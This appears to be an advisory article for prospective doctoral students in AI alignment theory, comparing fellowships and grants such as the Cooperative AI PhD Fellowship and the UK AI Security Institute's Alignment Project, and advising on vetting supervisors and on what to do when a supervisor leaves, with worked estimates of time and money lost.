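The Cooperative AI Foundation is taking applications for its PhD fellowship until 20 December 2026, but the fellowship no longer pays for a degree. The foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives the latest terms, and the table compares them with the two earlier rounds.

| Application deadline | Tuition | Living costs | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
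| October 2024 | Yes, where required | Up to $40,000 a year | The whole doctorate |
| November 2025 | Not offered | Up to $40,000 a year for a few candidates | Up to three years |
| December 2026 | No | No | One year, with possible extensions |

In its 2025 round, the Cooperative AI Foundation covered living costs only for applicants it ranked in the top 1%. With 240 applications, that means two or three students.

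Fellows in the 2027 round will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and invitations to the Foundation's events with travel paid. A theory student needs little computing, so much of the $7,000 could pay for travel to workshops, including ones that an external mentor attends. Students can hold the fellowship alongside other awards. For example, Annie Ulichney, a statistics student at Berkeley and a 2026 fellow, also has a US National Science Foundation fellowship.

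The topic has to involve cooperation problems between several parties. The Cooperative AI Foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system to one person, which rules out the off-switch game and probably most work on inferring a person's reward function. A thesis on programs that read each other's code would fit well. In its previous round, the Foundation gave theoretical analyses with very restrictive assumptions as an example of work less likely to matter for future systems, so a theorist should say in the two-page proposal which assumption they expect to weaken.

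Anyone already enrolled, or planning to start in 2027, can apply without a nomination, and the Foundation aims to decide by the end of January. Applying is worthwhile, but accepting an unfunded place in the hope of getting this funding is too risky.

### Grants for professors and organisations

The Alignment Project funds researchers through their institutions. Lead applicants need an employment contract with their institution for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students can take part only as collaborators. In countries where universities employ doctoral students, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, a student could in principle lead a project.

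Grants in the first round ran from £50,000 to £1 million, with a recommended length of 6 to 24 months. The UK AI Security Institute had no preference between theory and experiments. The money can pay salaries, but "training and development" is not an eligible cost, and even a two-year grant covers only half of a four-year degree. A professor who wants to use one for a student should ask whether fees are eligible and who pays after the grant ends. These grants suit a postdoc better, and a postdoc who can check proofs may be very useful to the professor's existing students.

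The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has no current funding round. In the first round, the Institute received more than 800 applications and funded 60, about 7%. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round was coming. By August, however, the Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the Institute expects to run other academic grants. Its *Grants* page also describes a Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project to researchers at universities and nonprofits. The fund's focus on misuse and security suits experiments better than agent foundations.

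Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have a current fellowship for doctoral students in alignment theory. Its 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, is for founders of AI safety initiatives. A founder could propose an organisation that mentors students, but that wouldn't pay for anyone's degree. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $500,000 for two of Elad Hazan's students at Princeton, or $62,500 per student per year. A professor with a particular student in mind could ask whether it would make a similar grant.

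| Programme | Who gets the money | Useful for a degree starting in 2027? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | Student | No, unless it reopens |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Student | For travel and computing only |
| Alignment Project | Professor's institution | Only if a professor already has a grant |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Professor's institution | Probably not for theory |
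| Project Tailwind | Founders | No |

### Whether the money creates supervisors

Fellowships mostly fill places that supervisors already have. A fellowship can open a new place if a supervisor has time for another student but no money to fund one, but not if the supervisor has no time or, in the humanities at Oxford, has already reached the limit of six students.

Grants can create supervisors by bringing professors from other fields into alignment. Suppose a fifth of the Alignment Project's 60 grants went to professors who could supervise theory, and a third of those 12 kept working on alignment afterwards. That would add four supervisors, who together would take 3.2 new students a year across all topics, under the earlier assumptions. Both fractions are guesses. By comparison, a class of eight fellows adds no supervisors until some of them become professors.

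These grants are too short. A learning theorist who spends 18 months on alignment and then returns to other work has hardly had time to take on a student. Funders who want more supervisors would probably do better to offer a smaller sum for five years, on condition that the professor takes on a student.

### Questions to settle before accepting a place

A student should ask the supervisor these questions between getting an offer and accepting it. An applicant to Oxford or Mila, where finding a supervisor comes first, can ask earlier.

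| Ask the supervisor | What a good answer includes | Ask a current student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many doctoral students do you have, and how many will finish before I start? | Numbers, including students shared with other professors | How long do you wait for comments on a proof? |
| Who will meet me every week? | A name and, for a postdoc, the date the contract ends | When was your last meeting, and who was there? |
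| Are you planning any leave, or any work for a company or nonprofit? | Dates, and the number of days a week | Did meetings change during the last sabbatical or outside job? |
| Could I change topic in the second year? | What the source of my funding requires | Has anyone changed topic, and did they keep their funding? |
| Who will be my second supervisor? | Someone who has already agreed and can check the main proof | Has your second supervisor read a chapter? |

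The number of students matters because a professor's time is limited. Someone with five hours a week for doctoral students can give five of them an hour each, but twelve would get only 25 minutes. That may be enough if a good postdoc reads the proofs, but not if nobody else in the group understands them.

A supervisor may not answer the question about leaving fully, even if they are honest. Professors who are negotiating with a company often can't say so, and many who leave had no such plan two years earlier. It's more useful to ask what would happen to the student's funding and supervision if the professor left. If a supervisor has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance over a five-year degree is

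1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If each supervisor has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance of losing yours within five years is 41%. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for this field, but Daniel Murfet, one of the nine supervisors in the first table, left academia in 2025.

The student should then speak to at least three people in the group, separately and preferably by phone. One should be close to finishing, since problems with supervision often appear late, and another should be somebody the professor didn't suggest. Recent theses and papers are a better source of names than the group's web page. Former students can speak more freely, although they may still need references from the professor.

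Prospective students learn more by asking a supervisor's current students for facts than for opinions. Almost any student will call a supervisor "supportive", but fewer will make up the date of their last meeting. If the professor promises weekly meetings and two students say their last one was months ago, the prospective student should believe them. In a group of two or three, students may avoid criticising anyone because they would be easy to identify, so a vague answer there isn't necessarily a bad sign.

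It also helps to send the supervisor a short email afterwards that records what they agreed to, especially about topic and funding. The email will be useful if a new head of department asks two years later what the supervisor promised, though it won't bind the university.

### When the supervisor leaves

The student can stay with a new supervisor, transfer to another university, or stay and keep the old supervisor as co-supervisor.

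Keeping the old supervisor is usually best for the thesis, provided someone at the student's university takes formal responsibility. It works best when the supervisor moves to another university, because supervising is still part of their job. A supervisor who joins a company may need the employer's permission and may have to drop topics close to its products. If the supervisor joins a nonprofit, the student has to settle the questions about publication and time described in the previous section. In each case, the student should get a date for the first meeting after the move, because supervisors who mean to continue don't always do so after starting a new job.

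Transferring makes sense mainly in the first year or so, when a student has the least to lose, or when nobody else at the current university can check the work. The new university has to admit the student and may require new courses or examinations. A student who followed David Krueger from Cambridge to Montréal, for example, would have faced a different degree structure.

The source of the money affects this choice too. A university scholarship normally stays at the university. A personal fellowship may move with the student if the funder agrees. The UK AI Security Institute ends the funding agreement for an Alignment Project grant if the applicant moves to another university. If the applicant is the supervisor, a student whose salary comes from the grant could lose both supervisor and salary, even if the student stays.

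#### Oxford

In Oxford's humanities, a student whose supervisor is leaving should write to the director of graduate studies as soon as the departure is certain and suggest possible successors. If the supervisor is moving to another university, the student can use the same letter to ask the faculty board to approve them as co-supervisor. The rule that allows this mentions only other universities, so a supervisor who joins a company would probably need to be appointed as an outside specialist instead.

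Scholarships held through Oxford should continue, but the student should get this in writing. A UK student visa depends on the university that sponsors it, so the student needs a new one to transfer to another university, but not normally to change supervisor. Some foreign students in technical subjects also need a security clearance called ATAS, and may need a new certificate if their research changes.

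#### Montréal

When a doctoral student at the Université de Montréal loses a supervisor, the dean's office has a term to start finding a replacement. The office is unlikely to know who can check a proof about embedded agents, so it is better for the student to send it two or three names in the first week than to wait.

Funding is the greater risk when a student changes supervisors. The student's money may come from the old supervisor's own grants, so the student should ask the department which payments will stop, and when, before discussing topics with a new supervisor. The new supervisor may agree to supervise the student but be unable to fund them.

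A Canadian study permit doesn't depend on the supervisor either, but a student who moves to another Canadian university usually needs a new permit. In both countries, the university's international office should check the plan before the student withdraws.

A Berkeley student whose advisor leaves has to find another regular faculty member, even if the old advisor stays on as an off-campus co-advisor.

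### A departure in the second year

Suppose a student starts a four-year degree in October 2027, with funding until the end of September 2031. In January 2029, the supervisor announces that they will leave at the end of March. The student has finished one chapter and is halfway through the next.

The table estimates how many months of work the student loses. "Half speed" for four months, for example, means two months lost. The figures are assumptions, since nobody seems to have collected data on this.

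| Stage | Co-supervisor already appointed | No co-supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a new main supervisor | 0 | 2 (four months at half speed) |
| Waiting for approval | 0 | 0.5 (one month at half speed) |
| New main supervisor learns the thesis | 0.5 (two months at three-quarter speed) | 1 (three months at two-thirds speed) |
| Finding a new second supervisor | 1 (four months at three-quarter speed) | 0 |
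| Reworking a chapter to suit the new supervisor | 0 | 4 |
| **Total months lost** | **1.5** | **7.5** |

The student finishes in mid-November 2031 with a co-supervisor and in mid-May 2032 without one. At $40,000 a year, the extra living costs are $5,000 in the first case and $25,000 in the second. The longer delay may also require a visa extension, because a UK student visa for a degree of this length normally expires four months after the course ends.

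Reworking a chapter accounts for more than half of the 7.5 months. A student who finds a new supervisor working on nearly the same topic might avoid that and lose only 3.5 months, in which case the co-supervisor would have saved two months instead of six. In alignment theory, most universities are unlikely to have such a supervisor.

The co-supervisor also has to know the thesis. Oxford sometimes appoints a second supervisor mainly for their experience of guiding students, and that person may never have read a proof in the thesis. A student who has to rework the chapter loses 5.5 months even with a co-supervisor.

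Following the old supervisor to the new university would probably take longer than finding a new supervisor and reworking a chapter. If the new university admits students only in the autumn, the student might wait from March to September 2029 without a settled place, and might then have to take a year of required courses.

If a supervisor has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance of leaving within four years is about 19%, so a well-matched co-supervisor saves the student a little over one month on average. That is worthwhile if it takes one joint meeting a term. To get the full benefit, the student would need to have the co-supervisor check the main theorem of the first chapter before the end of the first year, while the original supervisor is still there to explain it.
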